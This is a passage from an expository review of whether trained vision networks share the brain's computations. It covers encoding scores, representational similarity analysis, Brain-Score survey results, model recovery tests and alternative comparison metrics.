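A defender of contravariance can better reply that drawing one small picture is an easy task, and that a network with so many more patterns than its model is far from minimal. The evidence is also narrow, since it consists of the skull and two other Picbreeder images, and much of it depends on judging pictures by eye. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a follow-up, nevertheless claims that the tidy kind of organisation is rare among all the representations that solve a given problem, and that most current learning methods will probably miss it. If this held for vision, it would count against the third premise.

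The skull networks came from two different search procedures, so they don't show how much variety gradient descent alone can produce. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) addresses this for recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back and so can carry information over time. Its method trains a network on a standard neuroscience task, then trains another with a penalty whenever its activity can be linearly predicted from the earlier network's, and repeats. The later networks still solved the tasks, but they held information in continually changing patterns of activity, whereas the usual solution holds it in a stable or slowly changing pattern. Some of them did better than the usual solution under difficult conditions unlike those in training.

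Yamins and Nayebi cite contrary evidence from experiments in which harder tasks made the dynamics of separately trained recurrent networks more alike, while their weights became less alike. This evidence is compatible with the earlier finding. Without a penalty, gradient descent may repeatedly reach the same one of several workable solutions, and harder tasks may make this more likely. Agreement among many trained networks would then result partly from gradient descent, and there would be no particular reason to expect a brain that learns by other means to use the same solution.

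## Surveys comparing existing networks with recorded brain activity

The theorems leave open whether real brains and trained networks meet their conditions, but researchers can look for the resemblance directly. They present the same images to a network and to a person or animal, record the activity in both, and measure how well the two match. Engineers built most of these networks for other purposes, so the comparisons are surveys, in which nobody changed one property of a network while holding the rest fixed. In the early surveys, networks that recognised objects better also matched the brain better. Recent surveys have produced conflicting evidence about whether this is still true.

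### How to compute an encoding score

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, computed encoding scores using a procedure that later studies have broadly followed. They showed two macaque monkeys 5,760 pictures, each for a tenth of a second, while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. (One site may include several neighbouring cells.) They counted the electrical pulses, or spikes, at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared, then averaged the counts over repeated showings to get one number per picture and site.

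They then ran the same pictures through a network and noted the activity of the units in one layer. For each site, a linear regression finds weights w and a constant b for which the prediction

r̂(i) = w · a(i) + b

comes close to the recorded response r(i), where a(i) is the list of unit activities for picture i. The regression uses only some of the pictures. With the weights now fixed, the researchers predict the site's responses to the remaining pictures and check how well they did.

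Testing on new pictures is essential because a regression with as many weights as pictures can reproduce any set of responses, even random numbers. A layer of a modern network often has more units than the experiment has pictures, so researchers usually regularise the fit too, which means that they restrict the weights. Ridge regression, for example, minimises

Σ (r(i) − w · a(i) − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where a larger λ forces the weights to be smaller. Another method, partial least squares, condenses the units into a few weighted sums and fits only those.

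The last step corrects for noise. A cell never responds in exactly the same way twice, so even a perfect model could not predict everything the electrodes record. Researchers estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, from how well repeated recordings agree. If 72% of the variation in a site's responses is repeatable and a network's predictions account for 36% of the total variation, the corrected score is 0.36/0.72, or 50% of the explainable variance. The score for a whole area is the median over its sites.

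In people, researchers usually record brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing many thousands of cells. The procedure is otherwise the same, with voxels in place of sites.

A high encoding score is evidence for the third grade of sameness, linearly readable information. But the regression only predicts the brain's activity from the network's, and weak alignment would also require the brain's activity to predict the network's.

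### How representational similarity analysis works

RSA avoids fitting weights. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, chose it because some of their models had nearly three million units, and estimating a weight for each would have taken far more data than they had. They used 96 colour images of isolated objects, including faces, bodies and artificial things. For each pair of images, they measured the difference between the two patterns of activity in human IT as one minus their correlation. The values for all 4,560 pairs form a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix.

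They made the same kind of table for each model and compared it with the brain's using a rank correlation, Kendall's τ. This statistic takes two entries at a time and checks whether the same one is larger in both tables. If both IT and the model represent two faces as more alike than a face and a chair, the score rises. A value of 1 means that the two tables rank all the pairs identically, and a value near 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

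RSA also has a noise ceiling, which researchers typically estimate from how well different people's tables agree. For human IT, its lower and upper bounds were 0.26 and 0.48, so a perfect model should score between them. The monkey recordings came from only two animals, too few to estimate a ceiling.

### The findings of 2014

Yamins and colleagues began with 5,935 small convolutional networks, each with one to three layers. The filter weights were random numbers, not learned by gradient descent, and the networks differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the range from which the random weights came. The researchers picked some networks at random, searched for others that categorised objects accurately, and searched for still others that predicted responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex well. Accuracy and IT prediction were correlated in every group, at 0.55 among the randomly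 chosen networks and 0.78 among those chosen for accuracy. The most accurate networks predicted IT responses as well as those chosen for predicting them. No single setting was nearly as informative as accuracy about how well a network predicted IT responses.

They then used a more elaborate search to build a four-layer network that categorised objects about as well as people do. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer just below explained 51.7% in V4, more than the top or bottom layers did. The researchers had used no brain recordings to build the network, so they had not engineered this match between the order of its layers and the order of the brain areas.

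One of their controls bears on the idea that networks become brain-like by imitating human labels. They tested an imaginary observer that knew each picture's category perfectly and nothing else. It predicted IT activity better than chance but significantly worse than the network did, and it explained almost none of the variance in V4, so knowing the right labels is not enough to predict activity in these areas. The pictures were computer renderings of objects on randomly chosen backgrounds, so the researchers knew each object's category without asking anyone to look. Although the categories were human ones, the network did not come to resemble IT by copying people's judgements of photographs.

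Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared 37 representations, including the layers of AlexNet, with recordings from people and monkeys. AlexNet's layers matched human IT and early visual cortex as follows:

| AlexNet layer | Match to human IT (τ) | Match to early visual cortex (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
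| 7 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 8 (category scores) | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Here too, the order of layers roughly follows the order of visual areas. The eighth layer, which training ties most closely to the labels, matches IT much worse than the seventh layer does.

AlexNet's seventh layer scored higher than every older model and higher than a combination of 27 of them, which scored 0.17, but it fell just short of the noise ceiling. Inferior temporal cortex (IT) separates animate from inanimate things more sharply than AlexNet does, and it groups human faces with animal faces even though they look quite different. To make up for these differences, the researchers trained three linear classifiers on the seventh layer to detect animate things, faces and bodies. They combined the classifiers with AlexNet's eight layers, using 11 weights fitted to human IT. The result scored 0.38 on images left out of the fitting,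 well inside the noise ceiling's range.

The researchers concluded that this representation fully explained their IT data, but the claim is weaker than it sounds. They had added the categories by hand and fitted the proportions to the brain recordings. The score of 0.38 was above the noise ceiling's lower bound of 0.26, which shows only that the recordings were too noisy to reveal any remaining difference.

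The title's contrast between supervised and unsupervised models also cannot show that labels made the difference, because depth and the amount of training data changed along with them. AlexNet had learned from 1.2 million labelled images. The older models that needed training got 884 images, and most of these models were much shallower than AlexNet.

The match between layers and areas is also weaker evidence than it first appeared that a network computes as the brain does. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on fMRI recordings from V1 to V4. A network with a separate branch for each area did not arrange the areas in a hierarchy. Predicting activity in these areas therefore does not require computing one area's representation from another's, so a network's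 layers can match V1 and V4 even if the network does not transform one representation into the other as the brain does.

### Brain-Score and the race to the top

Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) turned these comparisons into a public benchmark, *Brain-Score*, that ranks networks by their likeness to the brain. Researchers can now upload a model and compare it with brain activity and human choices across dozens of datasets, according to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page. For inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the standard method fits a separate linear map from each network layer to the recorded activity and keeps the best layer's score.

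Schrimpf and colleagues assumed that the networks most functionally similar to the brain will contain the mechanisms most like the brain's. This assumption allows an inference from the third grade of sameness to the fifth, but the ranking does not test the assumption.

At first, networks that classified images more accurately also seemed to be better models of the brain. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) report that an early Brain-Score analysis found a correlation of 0.92 between ImageNet accuracy and prediction of IT, though the correlation was already weaker among the most accurate networks. In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) reached the top of the Brain-Score ranking with CORnet-S, a network much shallower than most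 of its rivals. Its recurrent connections let the same units process an image several times. Among the variants tested, recurrence was the best predictor of both brain score and accuracy.

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, reported that every design they tested matched human IT equally well after being trained and fitted to the recordings. Fitting improved the match by 124%. They infer that training on ImageNet does not readily give features the relative importance they have in IT. They think the networks' shared structure, many layers of local nonlinear filters, matters more than their differences. If so, a network's rank is weak evidence about its design, and *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) lists a lack of discriminative power among the known problems with such rankings.

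### Better classifiers that predict IT less well

If training for recognition leads networks to the brain's computation, networks should become more like the brain as they improve, at least until they recognise objects as well as people do. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that the resemblance stopped growing well before that. In Brain-Score's data, networks predicted activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained roughly half of the neural variance. Above that accuracy, their predictions got worse as accuracy rose.

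These IT recordings come from the same experiment that Yamins and colleagues used in 2014, when their four-layer network explained 48.5%. The fitting methods differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, networks have become much better at recognizing images since then, and this seems to have done little to raise the share of IT's activity that the best ones explain.

The decline is among the networks that best predict neural activity at each level of accuracy (the Pareto frontier). The Brain-Score result is therefore sensitive to which networks are submitted. The network at the turning point was a recurrent one designed to improve neural prediction. A few such networks could raise the peak and make the scores of the more accurate networks after it, which were built for other purposes, look like a decline.

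Linsley and colleagues therefore also tested several hundred networks from TIMM, a public library that covers about a decade of computer vision. All of them had received their final training on ImageNet. The measure of human accuracy came from a year-long experiment in which five people labelled a large part of ImageNet's test images. Of the networks, 111 (30%) performed within the human range and four did better. The correlation between accuracy and IT prediction again turned from positive to negative. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that exceeds human accuracy, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a compact network from 2019.

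The recordings in this test have an unusual design, which the 2023 paper describes in more detail. Two monkeys looked at different points in each picture, so the researchers could map which parts of it made the cells respond. But each monkey saw only 14 pictures, and the 95 recording sites all lay in patches of IT that respond strongly to faces. Linsley and colleagues found the same trade-off in three other sets of IT recordings on Brain-Score, made with different pictures, which suggests that the decline is not limited to a few pictures or to face cells.

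Across 135 networks, including convolutional designs, transformers and networks trained without labels, higher accuracy did not always mean better prediction of activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). ConvNeXt Tiny, with an accuracy of 74.3%, predicted IT as well as a much larger network with 84.9%. Maps of what the networks' units and the monkeys' cells responded to suggest this may be because the best-fitting units of very accurate networks often responded to backgrounds, whereas the cells responded to faces and other objects. Training networks to rely on the parts of an image that people consider important improved the prediction of IT, so the networks' designs cannot have been what limited their scores.

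In the 2025 survey, the researchers looked for properties that might explain the trend. Among less accurate networks, prediction of IT improved with accuracy and the amount of training data. Among the more accurate ones, none of the design choices they examined, including size, depth, type of network and training data, explained the differences. Linsley and colleagues take this to suggest that the strategies behind superhuman accuracy are unrelated to those of primate vision. That conclusion is too strong, because if the accurate networks differ only slightly in how well they predict IT, noise in the recordings could hide the influence of any design choice.

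### A survey of 630 models with the opposite trend

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI recordings and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The recordings came from four people who had looked at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. The vision models processed the same photographs, and the language models processed a human-written caption for each one.

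Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), resembles RSA in that it compares tables of similarities and fits no weights. For each pair of images i and j, the similarity between the patterns xᵢ and xⱼ is

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

It equals 1 for identical patterns and approaches 0 for very different ones, and σ determines how quickly it falls. If K is the table for the model and L the table for a brain area, then

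CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

HSIC centres the two tables, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products, so CKA works much like a correlation between the tables. The researchers computed CKA for 180 areas of the cortex at a point three quarters of the way through each model. A model's alignment score is its average CKA over the nine areas (5%) that matched it best.

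Models that performed better tended to have higher alignment. For vision models, the correlation between alignment and ImageNet accuracy was 0.53, and it was similar on harder versions of the test. For language models, the correlation with a combined score on tests of reasoning and knowledge was 0.89. In both groups, a logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line, so each further gain in performance came with a smaller gain in alignment. The researchers describe the link between performance and alignment as convergent evolution towards brain-like strategies.

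A correlation of 0.53 means that accuracy accounts for about 28% of the variation in alignment among the vision models. Part of this is due to size, since larger models tend to be more accurate. Shen, Zhao and colleagues presented the same survey at the ICML conference in 2026 as *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*. After controlling for size, they report correlations of 0.31 for vision and 0.54 for language. Accuracy then accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the vision models' alignment that size doesn't explain.

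The language result is more striking, but it is weaker evidence about vision. The person who wrote each caption had already looked at the scene and picked out what mattered, so a language model that represents the caption well has received the result of human vision without doing any vision itself. The model's best matches also lay largely outside the visual areas, in regions that Shen and colleagues associate with abstract concepts and meaning.

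The researchers also followed some models through training. In one family of vision models, alignment had reached about 85% of its maximum after a fifth of the training, while accuracy was still rising. In a statistical test of whether past values of one quantity help predict future values of another, alignment helped predict performance in 9 of 10 cases, and performance helped predict alignment in 3 of 10. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step toward high performance. The order of events does not establish this, because anything a network acquires early in training will precede high accuracy, whether or not accuracy depends on it.

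### Why the two surveys might disagree

The two surveys overlap in their networks, since both took vision models from the TIMM library. They differ in almost everything else:

| | Linsley and colleagues, 2025 | Shen and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Macaque monkeys | Four people |
| Recordings | Electrodes in IT | fMRI across the cortex |
| Areas in the score | IT | The best-matching 5% of 180 areas |
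| Measure | Fitted weighted sum of units | CKA, with no fitted weights |
| Layer | The best one for each network | Fixed at three quarters of the depth |
| Summary of the trend | Best networks at each level of accuracy | One correlation and one curve for all models |
| Result | A rise, then a decline | A rise that slows down |

The choice of brain areas may be a likelier explanation than species, since DiCarlo and colleagues report that monkey and human IT are similar. A model can raise its score in the human survey by matching any nine areas, which need not include the counterpart of IT. fMRI also averages over so many cells that a network could match how a region broadly groups images but predict its individual cells poorly.

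Two measures can give very different impressions of how well a network matches the same recordings. In a 2014 study by Yamins and colleagues, the fitted predictions explained about half of the explainable variance at single IT sites. But a table of dissimilarities built from those predictions matched the table for the recorded IT sites almost as closely as noise allowed.

The summary statistic could also explain part of the conflict. If seven networks had accuracies of 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80% and explained 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 47 and 44% of the variance in IT, the scores would fall after 70%, but the correlation across all seven would be 0.83. A logarithmic curve would also miss the decline, because it either rises everywhere or falls everywhere. The positive correlation in the human survey therefore does not rule out a reversal among the best networks, although Shen and colleagues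 say that alignment keeps increasing as performance approaches its limit. A correlation computed only for vision models above 70% accuracy, with both measures and both kinds of recording, would be a fairer test.

The match to neural activity may level off rather than decline or keep rising. In controlled scaling experiments reported in EPFL's *New preprint* (2025), it levelled off as scale increased, while the match to behaviour kept improving. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf have since extended that work to eight datasets and more than 600 models.

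### What recordings from the scalp add

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It locates that activity only roughly but tracks it millisecond by millisecond. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) used EEG recordings from ten people to compare six convolutional networks with two vision transformers. The researchers fitted a linear map on 16,540 images and tested it on 200 others, each of which the participants had seen 80 times.

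When the researchers combined all the layers of each network, the correlations between predicted and recorded brain activity ranged from 0.640 to 0.677 across the eight networks. These differences are small compared with the variation among the ten people. AlexNet, the oldest of the eight, had the highest correlation, so more than a decade of progress in image recognition had brought no visible gain on this measure.

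The choice of which numbers to take from a transformer made a much larger difference. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch, plus one token that summarises the whole image. DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, scored 0.477 with only the summary token and 0.656 with all the patch tokens included. That gap is nearly five times the spread among the eight networks, so a researcher who used only the summary token would have wrongly concluded that transformers are far less brain-like than convolutional networks.

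Baghel and colleagues also conclude that transformers stay similar to the brain in their deep layers while convolutional networks do not, largely because of the transformer design. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only two transformers. To isolate the effect of design, they compared a convolutional and a transformer version of CLIP, but the overall scores were almost the same (0.659 and 0.640) once the patch tokens were included. The highest scores also came about 114 milliseconds after the image appeared, from electrodes at the back of the head, so they probably reflect early visual processing more than IT.

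### Too many differences at once

Even if the decline in IT prediction is real, the surveys cannot show what caused it. EVA-02 is a large transformer trained on a huge collection of images, and MobileNetV3 is a small convolutional network designed to run on phones. They differ in size, design, training data and training method. Any of these differences could have improved EVA-02's prediction of IT while another worsened it, so the two networks' equal scores might be a coincidence.

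Statistical controls help only when the properties vary separately, but engineers change many of them together. Newer networks tend to be larger and to have more training data, and they are more often transformers. Controlling for size, as Shen and colleagues did, leaves the other differences in place. Accuracy and the match to the brain may also rise together without either affecting the other, for example if varied training images improve both.

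The networks in a survey are also related to one another, since many are variants of a few successful designs and most of the vision models were trained on ImageNet. When Shen and colleagues grouped their models by the brain areas each one matched, the groups corresponded mainly to families with the same architecture. Yet they calculated the probability of the vision correlation arising by chance, less than 1 in 10⁴³, with a test that treats all 594 models as independent. Biologists who study convergent evolution correct for common ancestry, because ten species that inherited a trait from one ancestor are a single case of its evolution. Without a similar correction, the number of separate cases of convergence among the 594 models is unknown.

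## Whether a high similarity score can identify the same computation

A high encoding score is evidence that a network recognises objects by the same steps as the brain only if networks that take different steps get lower scores. So even if the surveys had agreed that one network matched the recordings from IT best, its score alone would not have shown that it takes the same steps. Researchers can check whether different steps lead to lower scores by putting a network they know completely in the brain's place. When they did, the highest score often went to the wrong network.

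### What follows from a good prediction

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, put the reasoning of many papers in the field into formal logic. These papers seem to rely on the rule "if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do", so they report a correlation and conclude that the model does what humans do. The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think nobody really believes the rule, because researchers accept that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Researchers do believe the converse, that a model which does what humans do will correlate with human data. Inferring a shared mechanism from this converse and a correlation is a fallacy called affirming the consequent.

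Their example is two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and show the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Either clock can be used to tell the time, but opening one reveals nothing about the inside of the other.

They also point out that researchers don't apply the rule when its result is unwelcome. If the rule were true, a model that doesn't do what humans do could not correlate with human data. But networks fail in ways humans don't. For example, a slight change to the pixels can make a network label an obvious panda a gibbon. Researchers usually respond that the network needs better training or a better design, and keep trusting the correlations.

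The natural reply is that science rarely works by deduction, and that a good prediction can make a shared mechanism more probable without proving it. Guest and Martin accept that a hedge such as "may" turns the argument into a probabilistic one, though they add that its premises must still be true of the world. Bayes' rule makes the premises explicit. If S means that brain and network share a mechanism, D that their mechanisms differ, and H that the network gets a high score, then

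P(S | H) / P(D | H) = [P(H | S) / P(H | D)] × [P(S) / P(D)].

The last term is the odds of a shared mechanism before seeing the score, and the middle term is the factor by which the score changes those odds. If the odds start at 1 to 9, and 90% of networks with the right mechanism score high but so do 80% of the others, a high score raises the odds only to 1 to 8. If just 9% of the others score high, it raises the odds to 10 to 9. For the two clocks, the factor is exactly 1, no matter how often one looks at the dials.

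A high similarity score can identify the same computation only if models with different mechanisms predict brain activity less well. Brain recordings cannot settle whether they do, because nobody knows the brain's mechanism. Researchers can settle it with a model recovery test, in which they choose the true model and check whether the comparison method identifies it.

### Putting a known network in the brain's place

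Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, found that very different networks predicted real neural recordings almost equally well. In IT, the standard deviation of the scores across networks was 0.016, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. V1 was the exception, because networks with a first stage engineered to imitate V1 scored clearly higher there. The similar scores in the other areas could mean that all the networks are equally good models, or that the score is a poor way to distinguish between them.

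To test whether a high similarity score can identify the same computation, the researchers used each of six networks in turn as a stand-in for the brain. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, and CORnet-S is recurrent. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 uses neither convolution nor attention to combine information from different patches of the image. The researchers sampled 3,000 units from each layer of the stand-in and showed it the object pictures that Brain-Score uses for V4 and IT. Then they tried to predict those units' responses from each of the six designs. The candidate with the correct design was a copy trained from different random weights, except for the mixer, where it was the identical network. This test was much easier than a real experiment because the data had no noise and the correct design was always among the candidates.

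In most layers, the correct design got the highest regression score, but in several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a different design did. When ResNet18 stood in for the brain, CORnet-S scored highest in some layers. A neuroscientist who trusted that result would have concluded that the system contains recurrent connections, which ResNet18 does not have. A residual network such as ResNet18 would be equivalent to a recurrent one if its layers shared their weights. ResNet18's layers do not, so this equivalence does not show that the two designs compute much the same thing.

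Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which fits no weights, did better. The correct design scored highest for every network tested, although some other designs scored nearly as high. Its lead grew when the researchers used all the units in a layer instead of a sample. Electrodes reach only a small fraction of the cells in a brain area, so real experiments are more like the tests that used a sample.

Photographs and images of rendered objects separated the right design from the wrong ones better than the texture and noise images that Brain-Score used for V1 and V2. Part of that difference may come from the number of images, because there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 in each of the other sets.

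No candidate in a real study has exactly the brain's design. Han and colleagues therefore removed the correct design from the list of candidates and asked only whether the scores could identify its family. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, two convolutional and one transformer. The two families' scores did not differ significantly in 10 of the target layers under regression and in 15 under CKA. Scores within each family varied so much that a researcher who tested only a few networks could easily have picked the wrong family.

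In the most troubling comparison, AlexNet predicted the brain as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, or slightly better. The comparison is not exact, because recording sites may pool several cells, which could make them easier to predict than single units. Even so, the regression score would hardly change if the brain really were an AlexNet, so the score can do little to distinguish a better model. Han and colleagues conclude that researchers will have to check a model's architecture separately, using standard anatomical and physiological methods.

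### Millions of simulated judgements

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) reports a model recovery test with realistic noise, using behaviour instead of brain activity. The data were about 4.5 million of the choices from an experiment in which people saw three photographs at a time and chose the odd one out. The photographs showed 1,854 objects.

They first fitted each of 20 networks to these choices. The fit multiplies the activity in a late layer by a table of adjustable weights, which can stretch and mix the units freely, and then takes the similarity S between each pair of photographs. If b and c are the most similar pair, a is probably the odd one out. In full, the probability of choosing a is

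exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)],

where T sets how random the choices are. People often disagree on this task, and one person's choice matches the majority of the others only 67.8% of the time. The researchers set T so that each network's simulated choices were equally variable.

One fitted network then generated a new set of choices in place of the human participants. The researchers refitted all 20 networks, including that one, from their original weights and compared how well they predicted these choices for new images. They ran 600 simulations at each of 18 amounts of training data, from 50 to 4.2 million trios of photographs.

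| Networks compared | Simulated choices used for fitting | How often the true network won |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Thousands | Under 20% |
| 20 | 100,000 | Under 50% |
| 20 | 4.2 million | Under 80% |
| 30 | 4.2 million | About 70% |

Guessing among 20 networks would be right 5% of the time, so a win after millions of trials is still good evidence if the true network is among the candidates, but few experiments are that large. The errors were also systematic. Four of the 20 networks ranked below second place on average when predicting their own data. One network, a version of CLIP, repeatedly won on data that other networks had generated, so a win by that network is weaker evidence than the overall success rate suggests.

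Identifying only the general type of the true network was not much easier. The highest-scoring network had the same kind of training as the true one (with labels, without them, or on images paired with text) 73.7% of the time, and the same kind of architecture (convolutional or transformer) 70.3% of the time.

Much of the difficulty in identifying the true network comes from the fitting, which pulls every network's similarities towards the human ones, so networks that started out different end up making similar predictions. The networks that had to change the most were the hardest to identify. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not make the true network easier to identify. Restricting the fit did, but the networks then predicted people's real choices much less well. An experimenter who picks the method with the best predictions will therefore tend to pick one that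 is poor at telling networks apart.

Avitan and Golan warn that their recovery rates do not apply to brain recordings, which give many continuous measurements per image, whereas a participant gives one choice. Han and colleagues simulated recordings but left out the noise. A test using simulated recordings with realistic noise would be more informative than either study.

### How dimensionality can raise a score

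A network can also score well because it represents many features, some of which the brain happens to represent too. Suppose natural images vary in 100 independent ways, all equally important, and a brain area encodes 10 of them. A network that encodes 10 of the 100 at random will explain 10% of the area's activity on average, and one that encodes 80 at random will explain 80%. The second network is not adapted to the brain, but testing it on new images will not show this, because its predictions do generalise.

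Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, studied a more careful version of this idea in simulations and then in real networks. They measured effective dimensionality, which estimates how many directions a layer's activity varies in:

ED = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. Three units that vary equally and independently have an ED of 3. If they always rise and fall together, it is 1. Across 568 layers, most of them from two sizes of ResNet, layers with higher ED tended to predict monkey IT better, and the same held for human fMRI. The depth of the layer and the number of weights in the network did not explain the trend.

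Elmoznino and Bonner do not regard this as a flaw in the method. High-dimensional layers were also better at learning new categories, so the brain may benefit from high dimensionality too. The data fit both readings, and a researcher can't tell from a high score whether the network encodes the right features or just a large number of features.

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, disagree about how much dimensionality matters. They found no good correlation between ED and prediction error across 516 layers from 32 networks. Their theory explains why there need not be one. When a regression learns from p images, its expected error is

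E(p) = Σ Wᵢ Eᵢ(p), with Eᵢ(p) = [κ² / (1 − γ)] × 1 / (pλᵢ + κ)².

Here Wᵢ is the share of the brain's activity that lies along the network's i-th principal component, and κ and γ depend on all the variances, on p and on the strength of regularisation. The regression learns faster along components with larger variance λᵢ. A network therefore predicts the brain's activity well when most of that activity lies along the network's high-variance components. ED depends on the variances but not on this alignment.

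The two groups used much the same IT recordings, so their disagreement probably comes from which networks they chose and how they measured them. Elmoznino and Bonner mainly used one family of networks, because ED is hard to compare between architectures, and averaged each feature over the image before computing ED. Their effect was weaker without this averaging. Canatar and colleagues mixed many architectures and did not average. High dimensionality can therefore raise a score, but not reliably enough to explain scores by itself.

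The theory also gives some support to the analogy between brains and networks. Canatar and colleagues combined the variances from a trained ResNet50 with the alignment from an untrained one, and vice versa, and calculated how well each hybrid would predict IT. The trained network's advantage came almost entirely from its alignment. Training had brought its main features closer to the brain's, rather than only increasing their number.

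Networks with equal scores can still fail in different ways. An error of 0.5 might lie entirely along one component or be spread evenly over a hundred, and Canatar and colleagues found considerable variety of this kind among networks with similar errors. Rankings may also depend on the number of images in the experiment. With few images, the regression learns almost nothing along a network's smaller components, so a network whose brain-like features lie along those components would rise in the ranking as more images were added.

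### Features that occur together

In photographs, a whippet's thin, arched outline nearly always comes with a short, smooth coat. Suppose a cell in inferior temporal (IT) cortex responds only to the outline and a unit in a network responds only to the coat. If the two features have a correlation of 0.9 across the photographs, the unit will explain 81% of the variance in the cell's responses, even though it responds to a different feature. Testing on held-out photographs won't reveal the difference, because outline and coat go together in those as well.

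Methods without fitted weights have the same weakness. Given photographs of whippets and poodles, a system that represents only the dogs' outlines and one that represents only their coats will both treat two whippets as alike and a whippet and a poodle as different, so RSA would give the two systems a high similarity score. Because these photographs make a high score likely whether the systems use the same feature or different ones, the score is weak evidence that they compute the same thing.

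An experimenter can break the link between outline and texture by using pictures that vary them separately. This seems to conflict with the finding by Han and colleagues that natural images were better than texture and noise for identifying a network. The two recommendations are compatible if the experimenter chooses pictures for which the candidate networks' predictions differ, whether the pictures look natural or artificial. Han and colleagues suggest, for example, testing whether distant parts of a picture affect each other's processing, which could distinguish a densely connected system from one with only local connections. Avitan and Golan also recommend images designed to make models' predictions differ.

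### Using other animals as the yardstick

Another way to improve the comparison is to change the measure of similarity. Alex Williams notes in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that researchers now use well over 30 measures and that some popular ones are nearly identical. RSA and CKA, for instance, become equivalent after a small change in how RSA centres the data. He also warns against confusing prediction with similarity, because a network may predict the brain well while the brain predicts the network badly.

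The example with 100 kinds of variation shows why the direction of the comparison matters. The network that encodes 80 of them explains 80% of the brain area's activity, but the area explains only 10% of the network's. If the network encoded exactly the same 10 as the brain area, both figures would be 100%.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose a principled way to choose both the direction and the method of comparison. No two brains are identical, so even a perfect model of monkey vision would need some translation before it matched a particular monkey. To find what translation is needed between two animals of the same species, the researchers look for the strictest set of functions that still predicts one animal's activity from another's as accurately as possible. They call this set the inter-animal transform class.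 A network should match an animal in both directions using only those functions, as another animal would.

The first test of the idea used a simulated species in which each animal was an AlexNet, and the networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. A linear map between two of these networks worked only moderately well in the middle layers because of the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its total input. In every layer, the two networks' activity was almost linearly related before this function was applied and less so afterwards. The linear relation returned in the total inputs to the next layer's units.

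The researchers therefore built a map that undoes the nonlinearity, applies a linear transformation and then reapplies the nonlinearity. It predicted one network from another better than ordinary regression, and nearly as well as a far more flexible seven-layer network trained on a million examples. It was also better at telling layers apart. Matching units one to one did worse at both prediction and telling layers apart. This is a little surprising, because the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi imply that networks that agree linearly at successive layers should have matching units. But the agreement here was only approximate, and the layers may have contained spare units.

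Results from real animals were similar but less clear. In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of the map again beat linear regression at predicting one mouse from the others. In human fMRI, ordinary regression was the best method the researchers tried, perhaps because each voxel averages over too many cells for the nonlinearity to show.

Using regression in both directions separated networks that had previously looked the same. One of them, TDANN, is trained with a constraint that makes neighbouring units respond alike, as neighbouring cells in cortex do. Earlier regressions from network to brain had found no difference between TDANN and networks without this constraint. When Thobani and colleagues also predicted the networks from the brain, versions of TDANN with a moderate constraint scored clearly higher. But if the recording misses some of an area's cells, this reverse regression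 may make a network seem to have features that the brain lacks, when they are only missing from the recording.

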